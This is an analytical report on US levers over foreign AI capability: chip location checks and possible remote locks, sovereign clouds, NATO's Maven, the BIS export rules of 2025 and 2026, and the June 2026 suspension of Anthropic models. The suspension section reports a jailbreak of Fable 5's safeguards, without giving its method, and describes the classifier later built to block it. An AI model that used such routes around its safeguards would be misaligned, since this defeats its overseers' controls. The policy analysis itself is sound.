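Reports differ on what the Chip Security Act would require. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a congressional press release saying that the Commerce Department would have to implement location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version does not require chipmakers to adopt location tracking or remote shutdown. The bill's text supports ZDNet Korea's account. Rehman (2026) explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill lists several acceptable mechanisms, including on-site audits, and leaves the choice to the Commerce Department, which would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects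 that an owner who expects a periodic audit could move chips away and bring them back. In early December 2026, the last committee chairman whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to put the bill into the annual defense act. Congress has passed a defense act every year for half a century but had not yet voted on this one.

Neither Nvidia's software nor the committee's version of the bill would let anyone switch off a chip. For now, location checks have only a panopticon effect, letting Nvidia see where chips are. A state that owns its chips and runs its own model can therefore keep fighting. It could also disconnect the data center, but the missing reports would alert Nvidia, which might then refuse to sell it more chips.

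A state could defeat a remote lock that needed an incoming command by keeping its data center off the network. If the chips instead needed a fresh code every few months, disconnecting would not help, because they would stop when the last code expired. Downloaded weights on a state's own chips would then fail the consent test and the opposition test, and the closest military comparison would be an American bomb in Belgium rather than a British Trident. The Chip Security Act directs the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, which could include locks. A buyer that suspected a hidden lock would have the same difficulty as an F-35 customer, because neither could easily inspect everything inside the product.

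### What a sovereign cloud changes

American companies now sell protection against some of these means of control. Meinhardt and colleagues reviewed the sovereignty products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI, and concluded that the products often change how customers depend on the companies without ending that dependence. Their review covers flagship offers and relies on public information, so it does not test how the products would work under an American order.

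The cheapest change is to add technical controls to an ordinary cloud. Data stay in the customer's country, and a customer of Microsoft's version can keep the encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems, so the company cannot read the stored data. These controls remove much of the supplier's ability to monitor the customer, but the supplier can still close the account because it owns and runs the machines. Microsoft and AWS have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues reasonably treat this promise as an admission that such an order could reach the companies. A lawsuit also takes time, and customers in allied countries lost access to the Anthropic models without warning in June 2026.

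A cloud run by a local partner offers more protection. In France, S3NS, which the defense company Thales controls, operates a cloud built on Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of French firms, does the same with Microsoft's. French staff hold the administrative controls, so Google and Microsoft employees cannot simply close a customer's account. The arrangement also aims to put the data beyond the reach of the CLOUD Act. But the software is still American, and the partner needs updates to keep it secure. AWS, by contrast, owns its European Sovereign Cloud through German subsidiaries and staffs it with EU residents. The staff might resist an order that AWS would have to obey, but Meinhardt and colleagues judge the legal protection narrower than that of the French ventures.

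Armed forces and intelligence agencies mostly use disconnected clouds, which run inside the customer's own secure buildings under cleared local staff. Google, Microsoft and AWS sell them, and AWS has built infrastructure for British intelligence agencies. If a cloud has no outside connection, the supplier cannot close the account, slow the service or read requests, but the customer still needs suppliers for new chips, repairs and better models. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about whether some disconnected clouds are as isolated as their sellers claim, and say that many European defense agencies may still be exposed to a shutdown.

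Nvidia and OpenAI sell different things as sovereign AI. Nvidia offers complete data centers, which it calls AI factories, along with software and open-weight models, and Meinhardt and colleagues found them in 25 countries. A state that owns such a center and downloads the models still depends on Nvidia for replacements and for software that would be expensive to rewrite for another company's chips. OpenAI had 18 national partnerships in June 2026, but its customers cannot own its models or inspect or modify the underlying system. A ChatGPT service running in a local data center can therefore satisfy a law on data storage and still fail the opposition test. A supplier can also abandon a sovereignty program without a government order, as OpenAI did when it shelved its British data center project.

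*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) warns that sales of this kind let private companies decide what sovereignty means. It distinguishes controlling what crosses a state's border from keeping outside powers out of decisions made inside it. Most sovereign clouds are strongest at border control, since their main selling point is keeping data in the country. Counting a state as an independent military actor requires evidence that outside powers are excluded from its decisions, and only a disconnected system comes close to providing that.

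### How long a disconnected system stays useful

Suppose a state owns 100,000 AI chips and has a local copy of a frontier model, and its supplier ends all deliveries, updates and support. If 5 percent of the working chips fail each year and the state cannot replace them, it will have 90,250 left after two years and about 77,400 after five. The 5 percent rate is an assumption, but a higher rate would not make much difference in a short war. At 10 percent a year, the state would still have 81,000 chips after two years. Technicians could also keep some servers running with parts from broken ones, as air forces do with grounded aircraft.

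The growth of other states' computing power matters more than chip failures. If computing power doubled every nine months, Epoch AI's estimate for chip sales, it would grow by a factor of 2^(24/9), or about 6.3, over two years. A rival that started with the same 100,000 chips and grew at that rate would have the equivalent of about 635,000. Its advantage over the cut-off state would be about 7 to 1, compared with 6.3 to 1 if none of the cut-off state's chips had failed.

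A state that loses its supplier is also left with an aging model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on a simulated attack against a company's network. The best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one from eighteen months earlier. A state that had lost its supplier at the start of that period would still have had about 92,600 of its chips, but it would have been left with the older model. Running that model more often would not necessarily close the gap, because repeated attempts do not help with steps it can never complete. The result comes from one kind of task, and no public model finished the whole attack. The old model would fall less far behind on routine work such as translation.

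If its opponent had the newest models, the state could fall well behind in cyber operations within eighteen months, long before hardware failures became serious. It could slow this by training its copy further or by switching to a newer open-weight model if someone released one.

War could also destroy chips much faster than ordinary failure does. Gupta reports that Iranian drones hit AWS data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026. If one raid destroyed half of the 100,000 chips, the cut-off state would be left with 50,000, while a state on good terms with its supplier could order replacements.

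### NATO's Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, shows how these means of control combine in practice. It merges data from satellites, radar and other sensors into one picture of the battlefield and helps commanders plan operations and choose targets. According to a Financial Times report relayed by bin.ua in *НАТО приймає на озброєння систему штучного інтелекту Palantir*, Maven lets 20 to 50 soldiers do intelligence work that once needed hundreds or thousands of analysts. NATO bought the system in March 2025 for its military headquarters in Europe, and announced that it had reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026.

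Palantir's head for Britain and Europe, Louis Mosley, told Reuters in October 2026 that neither the company nor the US government could switch Maven off remotely. He also said that customers can run it without Palantir staff, and that any staff who do help are citizens of the customer's country with the necessary security clearance. If he is right, Maven passes the consent test and, for the software itself, the opposition test. But Exame's *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA que desenvolveu* (2026) notes that this is the company's guarantee, not an independent technical finding. The F-35's manufacturers offer similar assurances, which leave open how long a customer could manage without support.

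Whether a supplier could stop NATO from using Maven depends on who hosts the system as well as who makes it. NATO has cleared Maven for use on its classified network, and Palantir offers to install its software on a customer's own machines or in a sovereign cloud. Exame cautions that NATO's configuration may differ from this general offer. The system would be hard to stop remotely if it ran on NATO's own servers with no connection to Palantir, but an American company hosting it in the cloud could stop it even if Palantir could not. NATO's engineers and programmers help to implement Maven, but Palantir develops the underlying software, so NATO would probably need Palantir to adapt it to major changes in the weapons and sensors that feed it.

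The language models inside Maven are easier to replace. NATO says the platform accepts models from different suppliers, including the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. An ally that lost access to one developer's models could therefore switch to another's without replacing the whole system, as long as it held the weights or had a supplier willing to keep providing access.

Even if NATO's headquarters could run a system without Palantir, a European ally such as Britain or the Netherlands could not use it against American wishes, because the United States is a member of the alliance. For that, a government needs its own copy of the system, its own machines and its own data. Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands have adopted Palantir's products, according to Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira*, which relays The Times of London. Germany and France have not adopted Maven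 for their own forces. German Vice Admiral Thomas Daum said that "allowing industry personnel access to national German datasets is out of the question." France has developed its own systems, Artemis and Arcadia. Experts whom the Financial Times consulted in 2025 regarded tools such as Artemis as alternatives to Maven, but not as direct competitors.

A producer state can replace a supplier that withdraws, as the United States did with Project Maven. The program began in 2017 with technology from Google, which left in 2018 after employees protested against the use of AI in war. The Pentagon could turn to other American companies, and Palantir now supplies the program. A European government that lost Palantir would have far fewer domestic firms to choose from, and would have to replace the software during the conflict that caused the break.

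An ally with its own copy of the software might still lose the data. In 2026 the American satellite company Planet Labs withheld images of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request, according to Gupta. European states have some satellites and radars of their own. Those that rely on American sources for most of their intelligence could keep Maven running after a break with Washington, but it would give their commanders a much poorer picture of the battlefield.

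## US rules on who may buy AI chips, 2025 to 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 it extended its license requirement for these chips to the whole world and published a schedule of how much AI computing power most countries could buy over the next three years. It abandoned the schedule four months later, before any company had to follow it, and issued a narrower rule in November 2026. Both rules bear on how many states could own enough chips to train or run a frontier model, because most of the world's AI chips come from companies that the US government can regulate.

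### Three groups of states

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses American chip exports. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, it issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule took effect at once, but companies had until 15 May to comply. It required a license to send advanced AI chips to any destination, then relaxed or tightened that requirement for three groups of states. The requirement also depended on where the buyer was headquartered, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by ordering chips for a subsidiary in Germany.

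The first group was the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in these places could import chips without individual licenses. In return, they had to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models, unless BIS agreed.

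At the other extreme, BIS would normally refuse any application to send advanced chips to Macau or to states under American arms embargoes, which US regulations call Country Group D:5. The group includes 22 states, among them China, Russia and Iran (National Law Review, 2026).

That left roughly 150 states in the middle, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Brazil and the Gulf monarchies. They could buy American chips only up to a limit.

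### The caps

BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing a limit by 15,832 converts it into H100 equivalents.

The last column of the table estimates how long the chips in each allowance would take to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training above which the rule's controls on model weights could apply. The estimate assumes that the chips use 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 runs half as fast as at 8 bits, and that they reach 40 percent of their peak speed.

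| Who could receive the chips | Limit in TPP | H100 equivalents | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| All ordinary buyers in one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 59 days |
| The same, if the government gave Washington security assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 | 29 days |
| One approved company in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 | 29 days |
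| One approved company in one country, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 | 11 days |
| One approved company in one country, end of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 9 days |

BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips belonging to an approved company did not count against the country limit of 50,000 H100 equivalents. A middle-group state with three approved companies could therefore have had 50,000 + 3 × 320,000, or about a million H100 equivalents, by the end of 2027. In practice, the total depended mainly on how many companies BIS approved, and approval normally also required an agreement between the two governments.

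American and allied cloud companies could get a broader approval that let them build data centers almost anywhere outside the embargoed states. BIS let them place no more than 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside the first group, and no more than 7 percent in any single country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total AI computing power in the United States.

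Five American companies own about 71 percent of the world's roughly 17 million H100 equivalents. If each had placed the maximum 7 percent of its chips in the same middle-group state, they could have installed about 850,000 there, seventeen times the state's ordinary allowance. The rule thus made it much easier for such a state to host American-owned chips than to own chips itself.

### Conditions on approved companies

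The conditions of approval would have limited a host government's control. A company approved for a single country had to give BIS a list of its customers every six months and show that its chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. BIS could inspect its records on site. If the US or the host government ended the agreement between them, BIS could withdraw the approval.

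Approved companies also needed procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips." The rule did not name host governments as a possible threat, but they are the best placed to seize data centers in their own countries. A host state that could not take over the machines would fail the opposition test even with hundreds of thousands of chips on its territory.

Another condition barred approved companies from having ties, including joint research, to "military end users." Read literally, this would have stopped an approved Indian company from doing research with the Indian army. BIS may have meant only hostile armed forces, since a separate clause banned support for the armed forces of embargoed states and for any others that BIS identified as a risk. A middle-group government therefore could not have been sure that its armed forces would be allowed to use the country's largest data centers.

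### The first controls on model weights

The rule also created the first American export control on model weights. According to the law firm Steptoe (2025), it applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS would normally refuse to allow exports of such weights to companies based outside the first group. Approved companies needed permission to train such models outside the first group, though they could adapt existing ones within limits.

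The control also applied to weights produced abroad. If an Indian company had trained a model of this size at home on Nvidia chips, it would have needed an American license to send the weights to a customer in Brazil.

BIS exempted open-weight models. It also did not restrict closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open-weight model already published, so each stronger open-weight release would have raised the threshold and narrowed the control.

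Approved companies could still let customers in the middle group send requests to a hosted frontier model and rent them chips for inference. Because these states could get the best closed models only as a service, open-weight models were the most valuable thing the rule allowed for a government worried about being cut off.

### How many actors the caps allowed

In early 2025, a middle-group state's allowance of 50,000 H100s was enough to train a strong model but too small to match the leaders. If the state put all of the chips into one site, it would have had about three times as many as the roughly 16,000 H100s Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. It would have had half as many as Elon Musk's company xAI, which had a cluster of about 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis by the end of 2024 and doubled it within months.

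Steptoe describes the company limits as designed to keep data centers in middle-group states at least twelve months, or one generation, behind what the most advanced models needed. The company limit was set to rise eightfold between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2027, doubling every eight months, slightly faster than world chip sales were growing. It would then have stayed level for the rest of 2027, and the country allowance would not have grown.

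The leaders moved ahead faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, while an approved company could then have held 100,000 in one middle-group country. OpenAI could not put all of its chips into a single training run, because many of them serve its users, but a run using 6% of them would still exceed 100,000.

Whether the caps would have reduced the number of independent actors depends on the opponent, because a system one generation old may still be enough against a neighbor that has none. The caps did not limit the 18 allies. If each ally had bought a frontier-scale cluster, 20 states would have had one, including the United States and China, making 190 pairs. Few of those pairs have any reason to fight, and all the allies would still have depended on American suppliers for renewal. But the rule would have limited how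 much compute middle-group states owned far more than how many states could own a lot.

### Arguments for and against the tiers

The preamble justifies the rule mainly by military and security risks. It cites an assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, and support powerful cyberattacks. Its argument for allowing sales with conditions instead of banning them is that the same models are expected to bring large benefits when trusted users run them securely.

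The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds an industrial motive. It says the United States must keep the technology onshore and ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails." The two aims fit together, since a state that runs its AI on American-owned infrastructure is easier to monitor and cut off.

BIS also argued that a published three-year plan would give industry predictability, but it declined to set limits beyond 2027 and planned to review later limits every year.

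Nvidia attacked the rule when it came out, saying it would hold back innovation and economic growth worldwide and restrict technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. The company would have lost sales, but its complaint about gaming computers does not fit the caps well, since they covered large quantities of data-center chips. Governments objected to their place in the ranking. Steptoe reports that the rule aggravated Poland and Israel, American allies in the middle group. Poland is a NATO member, so the ranking did not simply follow the alliance system.

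According to Steptoe, most critics argued that caps would push undecided states toward China. This argument was weak for hardware in 2025, because China could not have supplied 150 countries with large clusters. Steptoe put China's best chip four years behind America's and its total computing capacity at about a tenth of America's. The argument is stronger for models, because a state with a modest number of chips can download Chinese open-weight models for free, and caps on chips would have made efficient ones more attractive.

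### Eighteen months without a replacement

The Trump administration announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

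Announcing the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule did not remove it, so it stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. No one enforced it, but older controls on sales to China and some other states continued.

Since October 2023, BIS had barred exports of advanced chips to countries outside China if the chips were "for an entity" based in China. The rule did not clearly cover a Chinese company that rented time on someone else's chips, and BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers.

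Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centers in Malaysia, drew particular attention in Washington. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Megaspeed denies diverting any of them to China.

Meanwhile, US policy toward China itself loosened. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip sales to China with case-by-case review. Washington then licensed limited sales of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. A Chinese company could in principle buy some advanced chips under license while renting others in Malaysia without one.

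### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (RIN 0694-AK50), in mid-November 2026. It appeared in the Federal Register and took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The official citation appears in the title of an investor newsletter, Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

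The rule formally repealed the country groups, the company approvals for data centers and the control on model weights. The Commerce Department could still restrict named American models by other means, as it had already done with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

The main new restriction covers data centers that serve Chinese customers. A seller needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center outside the United States that gives or will give companies based in China or the other embargoed states access to more than 12 million TPP. That equals 758 H100s, or five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system. The limit is less than half of what the 2025 rule would have let a single buyer in the middle group import each year without a license. A Chinese developer would need many times the limit to train a frontier model.

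Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading work over several sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centers that share computing resources. Sellers must also find out who the data center's customers are and who owns them. If the data center refuses to answer, BIS presumes the seller knew about a forbidden use. The one exemption is for computing power that serves only commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

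The restriction applies to chips that are already installed. According to another article in the National Law Review (2026), an owner who later starts providing restricted access must first get permission from BIS, and a data center that was already providing it has 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. The United States therefore claims authority over whom a foreign owner may serve with chips that left the country years ago. It has no technical means to enforce this on a disconnected data center. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that operators who ignore the requirement could face future export restrictions, and that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions. The threat of export restrictions deters only owners who still want American goods.

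These rules do not limit what a state does with its own chips for its own purposes. The 12 million TPP restriction would not apply if the Malaysian army trained a model for itself, but it would apply if the Malaysian government wanted to share a large cluster with a Chinese developer.

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS says that chips sent to these countries are at higher than normal risk of being diverted. It decides case by case, considering how well each country controls its own exports and cooperates with American enforcement. American-based companies are exempt if their sellers file monthly reports on the shipments.

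This exemption has much the same effect as the placement limits of 2025. A Brazilian ministry needs a license for its own cluster, while an American cloud company can build one in Brazil without a license. If the ministry's application is delayed or denied, its obvious alternative is to rent from the American company. The earlier rule at least limited how much American companies could build in any one country.

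The legal basis for the restriction on renting is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The rule instead relies on existing law. BIS now says its 2023 wording already covered some of this renting, including cases where a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS advises companies that read the old rule more narrowly to disclose their violations voluntarily.

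The government was divided over the rule. BIS normally writes its own regulations, but its press release (BIS, 2026) describes this one as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States.

### What replaced the tiers

No public list now ranks all states. Some face a license requirement because of the November rule and others because of older regulations. Several of the largest buyers, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, have negotiated directly with Washington. For these buyers, access to chips depends on the particular deal and the companies it names. Holland & Knight reports that under the November rule, shipments to the Emirates need a license unless every party to them already has American approval.

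The American AI Exports Program offers a different kind of preference by promoting packages that combine the whole range of AI products, from data-center hardware to models and finished applications. President Trump ordered the program in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Groups of companies could submit proposals from April to June 2026, and the department intended to decide on each within 60 days of receiving a complete application, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2026).

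The US government also helps foreign customers pay. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports Standards Financing to New Global Strategies* lists the US International Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank among the agencies with new AI programs for developing countries. The approach is similar to that of the Biden administration, which also wanted other countries to build AI on American technology, but it uses loans instead of caps on chip purchases.

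A complete package is cheaper and simpler for a buyer than assembling the parts, but it is harder to replace. A state that buys only the chips from an American supplier can run a French or Chinese model on them, while one that takes its chips, cloud, model and applications from a single American group has to replace several layers at once after a cut-off. Dependent states therefore get more AI from these packages without becoming more independent, unless the contract gives them their own copy of the model weights and control of the machines.

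The United States also leads Pax Silica, a political group of states that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI. Washington launched it in December 2025, and its members issued the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. Joining does not guarantee access to chips. Singapore signed the group's founding declaration, and eleven months later BIS put it on the list of five countries that need licenses.

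### Whether a state can predict its access

The table below compares how the two rules treated some of these states. It leaves out the older license requirements and the restriction on serving Chinese customers, which applies everywhere outside the United States.

| State | Under the rule of January 2025 | Under the rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | No cap | No new license requirement |
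| Norway | No cap | No new license requirement, though an earlier press report had put it on the list |
| India | About 50,000 H100 equivalents, plus approved companies | No new license requirement |
| Malaysia | The same as India | License, except for American companies |
| United Arab Emirates | The same as India | License, except among approved parties |
| Israel | The same as India | No new license for importing chips, but tighter limits on having its own designs made |
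| China | Refusal in nearly all cases | Some purchases possible under license since January 2026; license for renting more than 12 million TPP abroad |

India and Poland have gained from the change because they can now buy without a cap. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil face more uncertainty than before. Under the 2025 rule, BIS would have presumed approval of licenses for chips within their allowance, but now it commits only to deciding each case individually.

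Israel does well under one part of the rules and badly under another. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli companies that design advanced chips cannot get the "authorized" status open to designers from closer allies, and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually. For a country that wants its own chips, this matters more than a cap on imports because it affects whether the country can keep replacing them.

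A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the current list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Before the rule appeared, the news site The Information reported that it would also cover Norway and South Africa, but the Tech Portal points out that neither was on the list as issued. Norway is a NATO member and was one of the 18 allies in 2025. The report may have been wrong or may have described an earlier draft, but it gives allied governments a reason not to treat their present freedom as permanent. The rule is interim and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so it may still change.

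On the whole, a state's access to chips is less predictable than it would have been under the tiers. The tiers set a three-year cap on chip imports for each middle-group state, so its government and outside forecasters knew roughly how much it could import legally. The present system sets no cap for any state, so forecasters estimating the size of India's or Malaysia's future cluster have to follow individual sales and licenses.

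But the three-year schedule provided little predictability in practice, because a new president ended it after four months. A government that had planned its armed forces' AI around an allowance of 50,000 chips would have had to redo its plans in May 2025, and one that planned around the freedom that followed might have had to do so in November 2026.

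## When access to a model was cut off or made conditional

On 12 June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer in the world. Users had no time to adjust, whereas chip buyers had months when the US rules on chips changed. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Allied governments also lost access, which some had spent the spring trying to get.

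### Allied access before June

An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had been available to selected organizations since early April. Anthropic did not offer it to the public because it was so good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. About 50 organizations received it through Project Glasswing, whose members search their own systems for flaws and repair them. They had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

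On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among those countries. Anthropic expanded access after several weeks of work with the US government and others, and each new member had to meet the company's security requirements before using the model. Anthropic decided which organizations in allied countries could use Mythos Preview, and no treaty or agreement between governments protected their access.

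EU institutions waited longer for access. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and officials of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, while OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic then met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and offered ENISA a place in Glasswing. ENISA would have been the first EU body to get the model, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June.

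The EU probably lost an offer of access to Mythos rather than a working service, though accounts differ. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the EU as losing access days after the offer. But Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an ENISA official confirmed the agency did not yet have active access, and Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source close to the talks who said the two sides were still working out terms.

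### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, has strong safeguards that block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that imposed a license requirement for foreign users of both models. The requirement took effect immediately and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

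The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. Amazon researchers had found the method, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised it with senior officials. The administration held that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

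Anthropic may have had some warning, though its customers had none. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. An allied government that relied on the model would have had no part in that conversation. Other American agencies also had little part in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026).

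Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow, that rival models could find the same software flaws without any jailbreak, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes later tests in which every model the company tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

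Anthropic was defending its own product, which made it a poor judge of the risk. But more than 80 cybersecurity leaders, at firms including Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter that made a similar argument and pointed out that the Chinese model remained freely available. If they were right, the order did not stop anyone who wanted to misuse the jailbreak. It did cut allies off from Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits flaws better than any other model.

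### A weak legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Such a letter can be confidential and needs no public consultation. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of listed countries such as China and Russia.

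That regulation applies to particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered every foreign person. The law firm Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using the regulation this way, but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services.

The larger dispute is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software, without a transfer of the technology, is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule on "deemed exports" complicates this, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But the rule applies only if the technology is "released," and a Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights or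 source code.

The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could extract some of a model's abilities without holding its weights, by sending the model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. But the regulations do not treat the machine-readable form of ordinary software as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count for more.

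Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The department withdrew the controls a week later. The order's doubtful legality did little to protect users, because the episode lasted 18 days and lawsuits rarely finish that fast. A foreign army that lost access to a model during a war would be in a worse position, since it would have to ask an American court to overrule the US government on national security while the fighting continued.

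### Release on conditions

The models came back in stages, and American organizations came first.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 to 30 June | Nobody | Approved US companies and agencies, more than 100 in all |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | The approved US organizations, with foreign partners still under discussion |

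Lutnick's letter of 26 June removed the license requirement for the organizations on an attached list and for their foreign employees. Chatham House notes that every organization on the list was American. A French engineer at a company on the list could therefore use Mythos 5 again before any French organization could. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time."

On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Foreign customers got back a slightly more restricted model, and none of their governments had helped decide the restrictions.

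Anthropic also committed to giving US officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, sharing threat reports with them before publication, assigning staff to joint research, and setting aside computing power for government testing. According to Bove, Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of talks had ensured Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests. These arrangements make another sudden shutdown less likely, since officials should find problems before release, but they also give Washington more influence over what foreign customers can buy.

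In the same month, OpenAI agreed to a government request to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. In late June, a foreign buyer could therefore get neither Anthropic's newest models nor OpenAI's.

### How allies reacted

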